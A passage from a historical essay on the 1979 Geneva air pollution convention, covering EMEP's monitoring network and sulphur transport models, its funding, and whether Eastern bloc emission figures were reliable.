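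The treaty also has no article on future protocols. Björkbom writes that Norway and Sweden tried to include one but failed, and Kakebeeke confirms that the omission was deliberate, because several Western governments did not want to consider extending the Convention. But Sokolovsky remembers a general assumption that protocols would follow. The text supports Björkbom and Kakebeeke, since it provides for amendments but not protocols. Amendments need consensus and bind only the states that accept them. The omission made little difference, because the parties could still negotiate further treaties, and the Executive Body later used its working groups to do so.

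### Why both blocs could sign

Weak duties removed the main reasons for staying out. East Germany, Poland and Czechoslovakia did not have to promise cuts they might be unable to make. Britain and West Germany did not have to pay for new equipment or face a claim from Norway. The Soviet Union could have the meeting it wanted without revealing its secrets. Western distrust of the East also mattered less, because a country that installs no expensive equipment loses nothing when its neighbour cheats. Björkbom says that a large majority on both sides of the Iron Curtain made sure the obligations would be undemanding, so the weakness was not a concession by one bloc to the other.

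The Nordic countries regretted that the Convention "had no teeth", as Kakebeeke puts it. The parliamentary assembly of the Council of Europe, an organisation of West European democracies, urged governments to sign but observed that signing and ratifying alone would not ensure effective policies. Still, a stricter treaty among the willing would have done little for Norway, which needed the unwilling countries to join because its sulphur came mostly from abroad. There is also some evidence that insisting on figures would have kept countries out. Britain, Poland and the United States all signed the Convention but declined to sign a 1985 protocol that required cuts.

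### Geneva and after

The ministers met in Geneva from 13 to 15 November 1979 under a Swedish chairman and a Hungarian vice-chairman, and adopted the Convention, the resolution and the declaration by acclamation. UNECE's *Report of the High-Level Meeting within the Framework of the ECE* (1980) suggests that the Soviet Union and its allies cared most about the occasion. The Soviet Union sent a deputy head of government, while Britain sent a junior minister. Brezhnev and the leaders of Hungary, Poland, Bulgaria and East Germany sent messages, but the report lists none from a Western leader. The meeting also asked Stanovnik to present its results to the next review conference of the Helsinki states, in Madrid, where the Soviet Union could hope for the mention it had failed to get at Belgrade.

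The Soviet Union, the United States, Britain, both German states and 17 other countries signed on 13 November. Another 12, including Denmark, signed on the 14th, bringing the total to 34 states. The Community also signed that day. The conference notice *High-Level Meeting within the Framework of the ECE* (1980) lists Albania, Cyprus and Malta as the only UNECE members that had not signed.

The Convention needed 24 ratifications to enter into force. According to the depositary's record, the United Nations' *Convention sur la pollution atmosphérique transfrontière à longue distance*, the Soviet Union ratified first, on 22 May 1980, followed by Soviet Ukraine and Soviet Belarus in June. Seven of the Community's members deposited their ratifications on 15 July 1982, together with the Community's own. Austria supplied the last one needed that December, and the Convention entered into force ninety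 days later, on 16 March 1983. The Community's instrument counted towards the 24, and without it the Convention would have entered into force four months later, after Turkey ratified.

Of the three doubtful allies, only East Germany had ratified by then. Czechoslovakia followed in December 1983 and Poland, one of Europe's largest sources of sulphur, in July 1985.

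## How did EMEP measure and calculate pollution across the Iron Curtain?

EMEP took its first samples in October 1977, two years before ministers signed the Convention and more than five before it entered into force. EMEP's own history lists three elements of its work: collecting emission data, measuring what is in the air and rain, and calculating how pollution travels and where it lands. The OECD programme had combined the same three elements. But some of EMEP's members were reluctant to let foreign experts visit their stations, and the Soviet Union would not reveal where its factories were.

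### From task force to network

After the Oslo meeting of December 1974, UNECE's environmental officials asked a task force to design a permanent programme. The task force met twice in 1976 and was chaired by Leslie Reed of the United Kingdom, whose government would soon dispute Norway's figures. Sliggers and Kakebeeke date the first session of the Steering Body, the committee of national experts that runs EMEP, to 31 August 1977. It elected a Dutch chairman, Toni Schneider, and vice-chairmen from Hungary, Sweden, the Soviet Union and Britain, though the number of vice-chairmen had been a difficult point.

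Three institutes did EMEP's central work. NILU, which had run the OECD programme, became the Chemical Coordinating Centre, responsible for the measurements. The Norwegian Meteorological Institute in Oslo became MSC-West, and the Institute of Applied Geophysics in Moscow, which also carried out the Soviet study of acid rain, became MSC-East. All three remained national institutes, and EMEP had no independent means of surveillance.

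The early meetings were stiff. Diplomats sat beside the experts to handle the politics, and UNECE's rules required every report in English, French and Russian. After several confrontations with the diplomats, the Steering Body won the right to issue its technical reports in English only. Much of the bargaining moved to the Geneva hotel where the Soviet modellers usually stayed. Schneider, who co-wrote this part of the history, credits the vodka there with solving problems that the official sessions could not. He was not a neutral observer, but the same small group did keep meeting for years.

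### Stations in quiet places

EMEP needed sites that would show average pollution over a wide region, so they had to be away from industry and heavy traffic. A station just downwind of a smelter, for example, would mostly measure the smelter's emissions. EMEP took its original siting rules from recommendations by the World Meteorological Organization (WMO). The resulting stations were rural, and some were very remote. High mountains were a poor choice because a station there may at times be above the polluted air.

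At first, EMEP's minimum programme covered sulphur dioxide and sulphate particles in the air, and sulphate and acidity in rain and snow. Each station collected a new sample every 24 hours. Tørseth, Aas and colleagues (2012), in *Introduction to the European Monitoring and Evaluation Programme (EMEP)*, explain that a longer sampling period would hide where the air came from. A weekly sample at a Swedish station might mix two days of air from Britain with three from Poland, and no later analysis could separate them. Hourly samples would have been better, but they were too expensive or impractical for this kind of chemical analysis.

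According to di Primio (1996), in *Monitoring and Verification in the European Air Pollution Regime*, the network grew from 46 stations in 14 countries between 1978 and 1980 to 87 stations in 24 countries by 1985. Between 1987 and 1989, the Chemical Coordinating Centre received data from 102 sites. The total stayed near 100 through the 1990s and reached 127 in 2009. However, many stations measured only part of what EMEP asked for. At the end of 1993, fewer than 30 were carrying out the full programme, which by then included nitrogen compounds and ozone.

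Stations were also unevenly spread between East and West. In the mid-1990s, di Primio found fairly dense coverage in western and central Europe but few stations in the east and south. In 2012, Tørseth and colleagues still considered Eastern Europe to have too few. This mattered because calculations for areas with few stations depend heavily on the emissions that governments report, and outsiders were least able to check the Soviet Union's reports.

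### Checking the laboratories

National laboratories analysed the samples with their own equipment and often their own methods. The Chemical Coordinating Centre issued a manual in 1977. Although the Centre could not make every country buy the same instruments, it could check whether different instruments gave the same results.

Every year the centre sent samples to all the laboratories and compared their results. Some of the samples were artificial mixtures whose composition it knew. The average of the reported values was always close to the expected one. After the centre had excluded one or two results that were far off, the rest mostly varied by 5 to 10 per cent. In two rounds around 1990, six laboratories produced more than 70 per cent of the excluded results, so the centre knew which laboratories needed help. When a laboratory read consistently too high or too low, the modellers could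 calculate a correction factor for it.

Sampling the air was harder to check than analysing the samples. In 1985 and 1986, several countries' samplers ran side by side at Langenbrügge in West Germany, and their results differed systematically by up to 20 per cent. Because different laboratories had analysed the samples, nobody could tell whether the samplers or the laboratories had caused the differences. A second trial, at Vavihill in Sweden in 1990, identified many of the errors that arise in sampling.

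The centre could run some checks without the laboratory's cooperation. Rainwater carries no overall electric charge, so the positive and negative ions in a sample should balance. From the late 1980s, stations measured all the main ions, and a large imbalance showed that the laboratory had missed or misread something. The centre also compared each sample's electrical conductivity with the value implied by its reported contents. A laboratory could still have passed both tests with invented figures, but it would have had to make up about ten quantities a day that agreed with one another.

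Station visits were the weak point in EMEP's checks. Experts from the centre travelled to stations to advise on equipment and methods, but Sliggers and Kakebeeke write that in the early days some Eastern bloc countries were slow to give permission, and the Convention gave the centre no right to insist. Test samples crossed borders more easily than inspectors and showed whether a laboratory could measure sulphate. They could not show whether its rain collector stood next to a boiler house, or whether staff took as much care over routine samples as over those they knew were tests.

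Inspections found faults of that kind. The centre had planned its visits as audits, but they became more like consultations. A 1992 review of 25 stations found that four may have been too close to a pollution source or too high up. If a similar share of the unvisited stations had the same problem, the network as a whole would still have been usable, but the readings from a country with only two or three stations might have been badly wrong.

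### Following the air for four days

MSC-West began running its model at the start of 1978. *Sulphur transport and dry deposition over Europe* (Eliassen and Saltbones, 1976) had already described an early version, and in one case aircraft samples confirmed the large sulphur plumes it had predicted.

Like the OECD programme's model, EMEP's model in the early 1980s traced air back along its path and then followed it forward, in EMEP's case over the 96 hours before it arrived. The model divided Europe into squares of 150 by 150 kilometres and treated the air as a box 1,000 metres high that drifted across them and collected sulphur from each. The modellers repeated the calculation four times a day for every square and station.

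Two equations describe what happens in the box. With *q* for the concentration of sulphur dioxide, *s* for sulphate, *Q* for the emissions below and *h* for the height of the box, they are:

change in *q* = 0.80 *Q*/*h* − (*v*/*h* + *k* + *w*) *q*

change in *s* = 0.05 *Q*/*h* + *k* *q* − *d* *s*

The first term in each equation is the sulphur the box picks up. The model assumes that 15 per cent of the sulphur falls straight back into the square that released it and that 5 per cent leaves the chimney as sulphate, so 80 per cent enters the box as sulphur dioxide. The other terms describe how sulphur dioxide settles on the ground (*v*/*h*), turns into sulphate (*k*) or washes out in rain (*w*), and how sulphate is lost at a single rate of its own (*d*).

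Alcamo and Bartnicki (1986) list the values for sulphur removal and conversion in a table in *Atmospheric Computations to Assess Acidification in Europe*, a collection of papers from a meeting in Warsaw. As hourly rates, they mean that about 2.9 per cent of the sulphur dioxide in the box settles each hour and 0.7 per cent turns into sulphate. Rain removes about another 11 per cent an hour. Sulphate disappears at 1.4 per cent an hour, so it travels much further than sulphur dioxide.

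Suppose a square releases 100 tonnes of sulphur into the box and the weather stays dry for a day. Fifteen tonnes fall within the square. After 24 hours, about 34 tonnes are still in the air as sulphur dioxide and 11 as sulphate, and the other 40 have fallen along the way. If it then rains for six hours, only 14 of the 34 tonnes of sulphur dioxide remain. Six hours of rain remove as large a share of the sulphur dioxide as a whole dry day does, which helps explain why wet, mountainous southern Norway suffered so much from distant sources.

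This is a crude picture of the atmosphere. Nothing passes through the top or sides of the box, and sulphate leaves it at the same rate in rain and sunshine. The modellers also had a version in which the height of the box varied and the conversion to sulphate ran three times as fast in midsummer as in midwinter, and it matched the measurements better in a trial for 1980. The great advantage of the simple version was that the computer could track each country's pollution separately, because every loss is a fixed share of whatever the box holds and a tonne from Poland therefore behaves exactly like a tonne from Britain.

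### Oslo and Moscow

The two modelling centres divided the continent between them. At an informal meeting in Oslo in November 1978, to which Brundtland had invited the experts, the Soviet delegate announced that MSC-East would calculate how pollution spread inside the Soviet Union. It planned to send MSC-West only the transboundary fluxes, the amounts of sulphur crossing the western border. It would give separate figures for each 150-kilometre stretch of border and each six-hour period, and would distinguish Soviet sulphur from sulphur that had only passed through the country. MSC-West in Oslo would send the equivalent figures for pollution blowing east, and both centres would use the WMO's telecommunication network. The arrangement was cumbersome, and the centres later simplified it.

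MSC-East built its own model on the same principles as Oslo's. The Oslo model traced air back from the place where it arrived, while the Moscow model followed the plume outwards from each emitting square. Janna Mikhailova of the Moscow institute told the Warsaw meeting in September 1985 that measuring the fluxes with aircraft would cost 5 to 7 million roubles a year. The model needed far fewer flights, just enough to test it.

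Mikhailova also compared the deposition that the two models had calculated at several points on the map for April, July and September 1980. She found correlations of between 0.95 and 0.97, where 1 would mean that the two sets of figures rose and fell exactly together. This was a valuable check because neither side had to trust the other's computer program. However, two models can be highly correlated because they put heavy and light deposition in the same places, yet still disagree about the amounts. Models with the same basic design may also share the same mistakes.

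MSC-West's terms of reference also required it to cooperate with the British Meteorological Office, which made it harder for the British government to dismiss the results as Norwegian propaganda.

### Reading a row of the matrix

A source–receptor matrix adds up a year of such calculations. The matrix for 2000 in Sliggers and Kakebeeke, which is also the source of the British and Norwegian figures in the first section, gives sulphur in units of 100 tonnes. Emitting countries are in the columns and receiving countries are in the rows.

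It is easy to read the table the wrong way round, but the totals prevent this. Norway's row adds up to 743 units, while the bottom line puts all of Norway's own emissions at 131. Norway cannot have sent out 743 units if it released only 131, so its row must show what landed there. The main entries are:

| Source of the sulphur landing in Norway, 2000 | Units of 100 tonnes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Britain | 133 | 18% |
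| Germany | 64 | 9% |
| Poland | 62 | 8% |
| Russia | 59 | 8% |
| North Sea (mainly ships) | 58 | 8% |
| Norway itself | 37 | 5% |
| Spain | 32 | 4% |
| France | 30 | 4% |
| All other listed countries and seas | 172 | 23% |
| "Other" (no listed country or sea) | 96 | 13% |
| Total | 743 | 100% |

Britain was the largest single source, but the former Eastern bloc as a whole sent more. Poland, Russia and the other former members of the Warsaw Pact or the Soviet Union accounted for 171 units, or 23 per cent, excluding eastern Germany.

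The "other" row shows pollution that the model could not assign to a country. At 96 units, it is larger than any country's share except Britain's.

Governments had reservations about these tables at first, and it took many discussions before they accepted the method.

### How well did the calculations match the measurements?

Anton Eliassen and his colleagues in Oslo compared calculated and measured sulphur for the 58 months from January 1978 to October 1982. They reported "reasonable agreement", though the model tended to overestimate high concentrations of sulphur dioxide and underestimate low ones.

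Daily samples made a more demanding test possible. The modellers sorted nearly 1,500 days at one Danish station by wind direction. The model calculated an average sulphur dioxide concentration of 5.7 micrograms per cubic metre of air, against a measured 5.3. It also reproduced the differences between wind directions well, which is stronger evidence than the average. A model that exaggerated one country's sulphur and understated another's could still get the average right, but it would get the differences between directions wrong.

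The same method could also be used to check reported emissions. For a British station, Eliassen's group kept emissions in the model at their 1978 level and compared the calculated sulphur with the measurements over time. Measured sulphur fell relative to the calculated amounts, broadly in line with the cuts Britain had reported. The results for sulphate particles were erratic, so the check was rough and could confirm a substantial fall in emissions but not a small one. It also worked best where good independent figures already existed.

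MSC-East reported much larger errors. Its results were within a factor of two or three of the aircraft measurements, a difference Mikhailova considered to be within the accuracy of the measurements. If so, comparing the model with the aircraft measurements could have revealed only errors larger than this.

None of these tests checks the individual cells of the matrix. Joseph Alcamo, who studied the Oslo model's uncertainty at an East–West research institute near Vienna, pointed out that nobody can observe the long-term link between one country's emissions and deposition in a distant area. Modellers can also adjust their assumptions until the totals fit. Alcamo therefore thought that agreement with measurements was necessary but not sufficient.

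When MSC-West extended its averages from two years to four, each country's total changed by no more than 7 per cent, but single cells in the table changed by up to 30 per cent, and the small ones changed most. Weather alone shifted the annual deposition in a typical square by about 13 per cent. This suggests that Britain's 133 units are much more reliable than the 11 that the table assigns to Hungary, and both figures might have been different in a year with different winds.

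Forecasting also requires assuming that deposition rises and falls in proportion to emissions. Two Danish modellers, Berkowicz and Zlatev, warned at Warsaw that this assumption might not hold for nitrogen. In their model, doubling all emissions increased the nitrogen deposited by January rain and snow near the largest sources by only about a tenth. They had no measurements to confirm this result and presented it as a sign of a possible problem.

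Measurements and models later improved, though not everywhere. By 1999 the Chemical Coordinating Centre was grading its data by uncertainty, and *Data quality 1999, quality assurance, and field comparisons* (Aas, Hjellbrekke and colleagues, 2001) gives the grades for 99 stations. The best grade meant an uncertainty below 10 per cent and the worst one above 30 per cent, with a separate category for stations whose uncertainty was unknown. MSC-West replaced its drifting boxes with a model that calculates the exchange between fixed squares 50 kilometres wide, nine of which cover one of the old squares. Reviewers concluded in 2003 that Europe had no better regional model.

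The longest comparison covers 1980 to 2009, a period over which European governments reported a 73 per cent fall in sulphur emissions. At the roughly twenty stations with records that long, Tørseth and colleagues found that sulphate had fallen by 70 per cent in the air and 80 per cent in rain. Sulphur dioxide had fallen by 92 per cent, noticeably more than emissions. One suggested explanation is that the air could still oxidise as much sulphur dioxide as before but contained less of it, so a larger share turned into sulphate. The reported cuts were evidently real for Europe as a whole, but twenty stations are too few to confirm each country's figures.

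### Who paid for it?

Each country paid for its own stations, and the cost of the three centres was shared. In the early years the centres depended on voluntary payments, mainly from the Nordic countries and the Soviet Union, and on grants from the UN Environment Programme. Those grants were due to stop at the end of 1984, so in September 1984 the parties adopted the Convention's first protocol, which dealt with funding.

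The United Nations Treaty Series' *Protocol to the 1979 Convention on long-range transboundary air pollution* (1988) sets each country's share of EMEP's costs. The Soviet Union was to pay the most, 20.78 per cent, followed by West Germany with 15.73, France with 11.99 and Britain with 8.61. Norway, which hosted two of EMEP's centres, was to pay 1.13 per cent. The Soviet Union and its allies, including Ukraine and Belarus, which had separate seats, were to pay 31 per cent in total. Payments by the United States and Canada remained voluntary because they were outside the area EMEP monitored, but the United States was the first to accept the protocol.

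Countries could pay in convertible currency, in non-convertible currency or in kind. Without this choice, the Eastern governments might have found it hard to join, because they were short of dollars and West German marks and their own money was almost useless abroad. Contributions in kind included what host countries provided for their centres, so the Soviet Union could presumably cover much of its share through the work of MSC-East in Moscow.

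East Germany took the currency clause furthest. When it joined in December 1986, it declared that it would pay its 2.74 per cent share in its own currency and that EMEP could spend the money only on East German goods and services. EMEP could not use it to pay a chemist in Norway, for example. The protocol allowed payment in that currency but had no provision on tying the money to purchases from the contributing country.

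The modellers at MSC-East in Moscow did not have enough computing power, and they could not buy a Western computer with roubles. EMEP's officers arranged for a small part of the centre's budget to be in convertible currency, enough for a modern portable computer. American export controls then blocked the sale. The computer reached the centre only after what Sliggers and Kakebeeke describe as serious multilateral negotiations.

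When the protocol entered into force in January 1988, about a tenth of the costs fell to countries that had not yet joined, including Italy and Poland. Any change to the shares needed consensus, which caused trouble once the parties began to follow the UN's general scale for dividing its expenses. According to UNECE (2000), Germany protested at the steep rise in its contribution and argued that it had no legal obligation to pay a share it had never agreed to. By 2004 Germany's share was nearly 23 per cent of a budget of $2.1 million, and Russia's was under 3 per cent, or about $60,000. Belarus still paid in kind that year, according to UNECE (2004). Russia left the protocol in October 2024, according to InforMEA, a UN database of environmental treaties. MSC-East had moved to Ljubljana by then.

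## What did the Eastern bloc disclose, and could its figures be trusted?

EMEP's model needed sulphur emissions for each 150-kilometre square of Europe. The Soviet Union was willing to report its national total, but it would not release figures for individual squares during the Cold War. Foreign modellers had to judge the Soviet figures without seeing the data behind them.

### A map of industry

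About a thousand large plants produced 80 to 90 per cent of the sulphur that human activity released in Europe, the western part of the former Soviet Union and Turkey, according to a study from the early 1990s that AirClim (2025) makes available. A map of sulphur emissions therefore shows where the big power stations, smelters and refineries are, and roughly how large they are. If a square on the map releases 75,000 tonnes of sulphur a year, it may well contain a power station that burns 5 million tonnes of coal. Someone planning air raids could use such a map, as could an economist estimating output that the Soviet state did not publish.

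Sokolovsky, the Soviet negotiator, confirms in Sliggers and Kakebeeke the objection that figures by square would have revealed how industry was distributed. The military confrontation between the blocs ruled that out. According to *Environmental cooperation in 1970s helped ease Cold War tensions*, the Norwegian scientists also met resistance to placing monitoring stations inside the Soviet Union.

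Keeping the emissions map secret probably protected less than Soviet officials thought. American satellites had been photographing the country since 1960, and large power stations are hard to hide from above. The map would mainly have added how much fuel each plant burned, which outsiders could estimate roughly. *Emission Sources in the Soviet Union* (Ottar, 1984) used statistics on fuel, ores and industrial production to estimate emissions of 12 pollutants from 12 areas of the country. Those areas were too few to give much detail for such a large country, but Ottar, who had run the OECD programme, made the estimates without the secret map.

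### The border-flux compromise

To get around the problem, the Soviet delegate in Oslo in November 1978 offered to report border fluxes alongside the national total. Moscow would give a figure every six hours for all the air above each 150-kilometre segment of the border. It would list sulphur dioxide and sulphate separately and show how much of the sulphur came from Soviet sources and how much from other named countries. Soviet, Norwegian and American experts concluded that the results of the Moscow and Oslo models could be compared, and they suggested wording for the Convention's article on data exchange. Until 1991 the Moscow centre also calculated border fluxes for the Soviet Union's allies.

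The arrangement let other countries check the Soviet figures in several ways. The sulphur reported as crossing the border in a year could not exceed the national total. The amount had to vary with the wind, which foreign weather services could track, and stations further west should have detected the sulphur some hours later. Other countries could also compare Moscow's figures for sulphur arriving from the West with Oslo's.

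A single flux figure did hide the location of individual plants, because it could not show whether the source was large and distant or small and close. Suppose that a plant a day upwind of the border releases 100 tonnes of sulphur in dry weather. At the loss rates in EMEP's model, about 45 tonnes reach the border. A plant right beside the border needs to release only 53 tonnes to send the same amount across. But with a long series of six-hourly figures and good weather maps, an analyst could have traced the air back from several segments and narrowed down where the largest sources were. More detailed figures therefore concealed less, and the Soviet offer was quite detailed.

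A more serious weakness was that Moscow's modellers had calculated the fluxes from an emissions map they would not share, and nobody had measured them. If a ministry gave the modellers too low a figure for a smelter, the flux would also be too low, and a foreign reviewer could check every equation without finding the error. The fluxes also gave very little information about plants deep in the interior or sulphur that blew east. They could not confirm the national total, so any real check had to come from samples of air and rain.

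### What a downwind station could detect

If a country reports too little sulphur, the model will predict too little at the stations downwind, and the difference between prediction and measurement gives an idea of how much the country left out.

The source–receptor matrix for 2000 in Sliggers and Kakebeeke can show how well this works. About 157,000 tonnes of sulphur landed in Sweden that year, and the model attributed 27,600 tonnes of it to Poland, based on Poland's reported emissions. If Poland had really released twice as much as it reported, another 27,600 tonnes would have landed in Sweden, and the total would have been 18 per cent higher than the model predicted.

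It is doubtful whether anyone could have been sure of such a difference. Vestreng, Myhre and colleagues (2007), in *Twenty-five years of continuous sulphur dioxide emission reduction in Europe*, put the variation in sulphate from one year to the next at around 20 per cent, and samplers running side by side at Langenbrügge had differed by as much. If 20 per cent is the smallest excess worth arguing about, the smallest error that measurements can expose is 20 per cent divided by the suspected country's share of the deposition:

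| Place of measurement | Poland's share of the sulphur landing there, 2000 | Excess of real over reported Polish emissions needed to raise the total by 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 8% | 240% |
| Sweden | 18% | 114% |
| Lithuania | 35% | 57% |
| Poland | 58% | 34% |

On these assumptions, Poland could have released three times as much as it reported, and total deposition in Norway would not have revealed it. Stations inside Poland would have revealed even a much smaller error. The Soviet Union's reluctance to accept stations on its own territory may therefore have done more to hide any false total than keeping the map secret did.

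Daily samples make smaller errors in the reported figures detectable, because on days when the wind blows from Poland, most of the sulphur at a nearby station is Polish. Averaging over many stations and years also removes much of the random variation, but not mistakes that all the calculations share, such as a wrong rate for the conversion of sulphur dioxide to sulphate.

Even a clear excess does not show who is responsible, because the pollution could come from another country upwind or the model could be wrong. Vestreng and colleagues report that one of EMEP's later models overestimated sulphur dioxide by 4 per cent for 1980 but by 39 per cent for 2000, and they could not fully explain why. If a model can be that inaccurate when most emission reports are reasonably good, a similar gap in the 1980s would hardly have justified accusing a government of lying.

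Measurements are better at testing whether emissions have changed. A country that leaves out a third of its sulphur every year still reports the right percentage cut, because the error cancels out. But if it invents a cut, the concentrations measured at its stations will not fall to match. Vestreng and colleagues cite a comparison of trends up to 2000 in which reported emissions and measured sulphur dioxide both fell by about 90 per cent in Germany, Britain and several other countries. In the Czech Republic, Latvia and Lithuania, the two trends differed by only about 5 per cent. The match was worse in Belarus and Slovakia, where reported emissions fell by 80 to 85 per cent but measured sulphur dioxide fell by only 60 to 65 per cent. The location of the stations may explain this gap, since a mountain site or one near a foreign power station does not follow the national trend, but exaggerated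 cuts would produce a similar gap.

### The Soviet totals

Comparisons of Soviet emission figures can easily mislead because the figures cover different territories. In Vestreng and colleagues' list for the EMEP area, the 1990 emissions of Russia, Ukraine, Belarus, Moldova and the three Baltic states add up to 11.7 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, or 5.9 million tonnes of sulphur. *Sulfur and Nitrogen Budgets in the Territories of the Former Soviet Union* (Ryaboshapko, Paramonov and colleagues, 1999) gives nearly twice as much for the same year, 11.3 million tonnes of sulphur, but it covers the whole Soviet Union, including Central Asia and Siberia. A European inventory could properly leave out the Siberian city of Norilsk, which was the most intensive source of sulphur dioxide in the world.

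The official total for the whole country in 1990 was 7.9 million tonnes of sulphur, 30 per cent below the estimate by Ryaboshapko and colleagues. The gap of 3.4 million tonnes equals 6.8 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, nearly twice what Britain released that year. Ryaboshapko and colleagues put their uncertainty at 17 per cent either way, so even their lowest value, 9.4 million tonnes, is well above the official total. The official total for 1985 also falls below their range.

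They calculated how much sulphur the country's fuel contained, using data on fuel quality from about 500 oil fields and 65 coal regions. They then subtracted the sulphur in exported fuel, the sulphur that plants removed and the sulphur that stayed in the ash, and added emissions from other large sources. Western analysts in the 1980s had much less information. The CIA's *Environmental Protection in the Soviet Union* (1985) describes official statistics as "sparse" and relies largely on anecdotes from Soviet publications.

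Ryaboshapko and colleagues also compared emissions with deposition, and the clearest result was for nitrogen oxides. Using a model, they estimated that 4.6 million tonnes of nitrogen from these oxides fell on the Soviet Union in 1985. An estimate based on measurements was 4.8 million. Foreign sources accounted for 1.1 million tonnes of the modelled total, so the other 3.5 million had to come from inside the country, which was about twice the official figure for Soviet emissions.

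This calculation leaves out about 1.5 million tonnes of Soviet nitrogen that blew out of the country and about 1.1 million tonnes from natural sources such as soils and lightning, which largely offset each other. Including both puts human sources at 3.9 million tonnes (4.6 − 1.1 + 1.5 − 1.1), very close to the 3.8 million tonnes that the group had calculated separately from fuel use. But deposition over such a large country is hard to estimate. The lowest values the group considered possible for wet and dry deposition total only 2.7 million tonnes, which would lower the estimate for human sources to 2.0 million tonnes, not far from the official total. The official figure was very probably too low, but the balance does not prove it without the evidence from fuel use.

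The balance is of little use for checking the official sulphur total, because wind-blown soil also contains sulphur. Ryaboshapko and colleagues estimate that soil added 8.7 million tonnes of sulphur to the air over the Soviet Union each year, with a range from 4.4 to 13.1 million. With a range that wide, an error of 3.4 million tonnes in the official total could easily go undetected.

Bad statistics seem a more likely explanation for the low totals than deliberate falsification by the government. The nitrogen figures were further off than the sulphur figures, although sulphur was the pollutant that Norway and Sweden were pressing everyone to cut. A government that wanted to deceive its treaty partners would have had more reason to understate sulphur. The low totals also appeared in a yearbook for specialists that a Soviet geophysical observatory published in 1991, when there was less reason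 to keep up a deception. Ryaboshapko and colleagues advised the new states to check their methods. According to *New Data on Air-Pollution in the Former Soviet-Union*, the government had shown little concern about the size of its emissions before the late 1980s, so it is unlikely to have spent much on getting the figures right.

In 1977 a Soviet publication put sulphur emissions for 1972–73 at 11.8 million tonnes, so officials who later used much lower totals had some reason to doubt them. Secrecy also made errors harder to find, because few people outside the government could compare the totals with anything. According to *Released Data Reveals a Deadly Environment* in The Moscow Times, Boris Yeltsin's officials presented their report on pollution and public health as the first such disclosure in 70 years. This was something of an exaggeration, given the 1991 yearbook, but it was probably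 close to the truth for most Russians.

Russia's figures remained a problem because it sent EMEP only fragments of the sector-by-sector data needed for a continuous record from 1980. Vestreng and colleagues therefore filled in the Russian series with estimates from RAINS, a computer model that calculates emissions independently of the official reports. The resulting figures are useful for studying the air over Europe, but not for judging whether Russia reported honestly.

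### East Germany's state secret

East Germany hid its pollution mainly from its own people. In November 1982, its Council of Ministers made most information on the extent of environmental damage a state secret, at the urging of the Stasi, the secret police. According to Lernen aus der Geschichte, a German history education website, the government knew it could not afford to clean up soon and hoped to suppress criticism while it stabilised the economy. The measure also made it harder for Western journalists to support their reports with data.

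In the mid-1980s DIW, an economic research institute in West Berlin, nevertheless estimated that East Germany had emitted just under 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1982. West Germany, with more than twice the area, released 3 million. The institute also studied how the emissions were distributed within East Germany, the kind of information the Soviet Union was anxious to keep from EMEP.

East Germany's secrecy ended as the regime that had imposed it collapsed. The law gazette, *Gesetzblatt der Deutschen Demokratischen Republik* (1989), lists a new ordinance on environmental data dated 13 November 1989, four days after the Berlin Wall opened. The following year, the country's statistical yearbook, *Statistisches Jahrbuch DDR* (1990), gave sulphur dioxide emissions of 5.34 million tonnes for 1985, 5.56 million for 1987 and 5.20 million for 1989. It also included a table of emissions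 by district. More than three-quarters of the sulphur dioxide came from energy plants.

DIW's estimate was therefore quite good, even allowing for the difference in years. Sulphur dioxide was probably one of the easier pollutants to estimate from outside. In 1989 East Germany still got more than 70 per cent of its primary energy from lignite, a soft brown coal, and had almost no equipment to remove sulphur from the smoke. Anyone who knew roughly how much lignite the country burned and how much sulphur the lignite contained could work out most of the total. Outsiders could not so easily calculate what people in a particular town were breathing, or how many of them were ill.

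A West German report of May 1990, quoted by Umwelt im Unterricht, a German website for teachers, used the East German government's own data and described much of East Germany's air, water and soil as "catastrophically" polluted. The share of forests with clear damage was twice as high as in West Germany.

The published figures show that officials knew how much sulphur the country released and kept it from the public. Establishing whether East Germany also sent false totals to UNECE would require comparing these figures with its original reports. The yearbook's figure for 1985 does fit the later record. Vestreng and colleagues give 7.73 million tonnes for both German states that year, which leaves 2.39 million for West Germany. That is plausible for a country that had released 3 million in 1982 and was cutting its emissions. East Germany was not an eager partner in the Convention. In *Natur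 und Industrie im Sozialismus*, a history of East German environmental policy, Huff (2015) titles the section on the Convention "Hinhaltendes Taktieren", or stalling tactics.

### Poland and Czechoslovakia

The evidence on Poland and Czechoslovakia is thinner and mostly concerns the quality of their statistics. Vestreng and colleagues put Polish emissions at 4.1 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide in 1980 and 4.3 million in 1985. The two halves of Czechoslovakia together released 3.0 million tonnes in 1980 and 2.9 million in 1985. The Polish figures rise over a period when other countries were promising cuts, which is some evidence that nobody adjusted them to make Poland look good.

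Across Eastern Europe, reported sulphur emissions and solid fuel use changed almost in step during the 1980s. This is some evidence against faking, since a government that faked its sulphur figures would have had to fake its coal figures to match. But it doesn't show that the sulphur figures were accurate, because statisticians often calculate emissions by multiplying the coal burned by an assumed sulphur content. If they assume 1 per cent and the real figure is 1.3, the calculated emissions will follow coal use perfectly and still be nearly a quarter too low every year.

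The Czech Republic later estimated the uncertainty of its sulphur total at about five times that of West European countries, which mostly put theirs at 3 to 7 per cent. The figures for the 1980s are probably less reliable still. EMEP asks governments to recalculate all earlier years whenever their methods improve, but some go back only to 1990, so the figures for the years when the blocs were negotiating their first cuts are among the least corrected.

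### Gaps in the West

Sokolovsky claims that the Soviet Union was not alone in its secrecy. He notes that the United States never committed itself to giving EMEP a map of its emissions, and he takes this as indirect proof that the American position had much in common with the Soviet one. But the missing American map is weak evidence of secrecy, because North America lay outside EMEP's area. American figures would not have filled any gaps in EMEP's data, whereas the lack of a map of Soviet Ukraine left a gap in the middle of the area EMEP had to calculate.

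He would have had a better case against some European governments. By 2006, fifteen years after the Cold War ended, only 12 parties, covering about a quarter of Europe's emissions, had ever reported emissions by sector for each square of EMEP's newer 50-kilometre grid. For much of the rest, the modellers had to distribute the national totals, mainly according to the location of large plants. Only 19 of the 44 countries that Vestreng and colleagues list had supplied a complete and consistent record of sulphur emissions since 1980. Luxembourg and Iceland were among those with the largest gaps. In such small countries, the reason was more likely a shortage of staff to compile the figures than military secrecy. Between 1990 and the mid-2000s, governments did not submit about 10 per cent of the sector data on sulphur dioxide, and EMEP had to replace another 30 per cent with independent estimates.

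Countries have since come to report more openly, but not much more uniformly. According to CEIP, the EMEP centre that now collects the inventories, most parties gave no estimate of uncertainty in 2020. Germany put the uncertainty of its nitrogen oxide emissions at 6.9 per cent, and Denmark at 56 per cent. The two countries probably calculated uncertainty in different ways, since Danish statistics are unlikely to be eight times worse than German ones.

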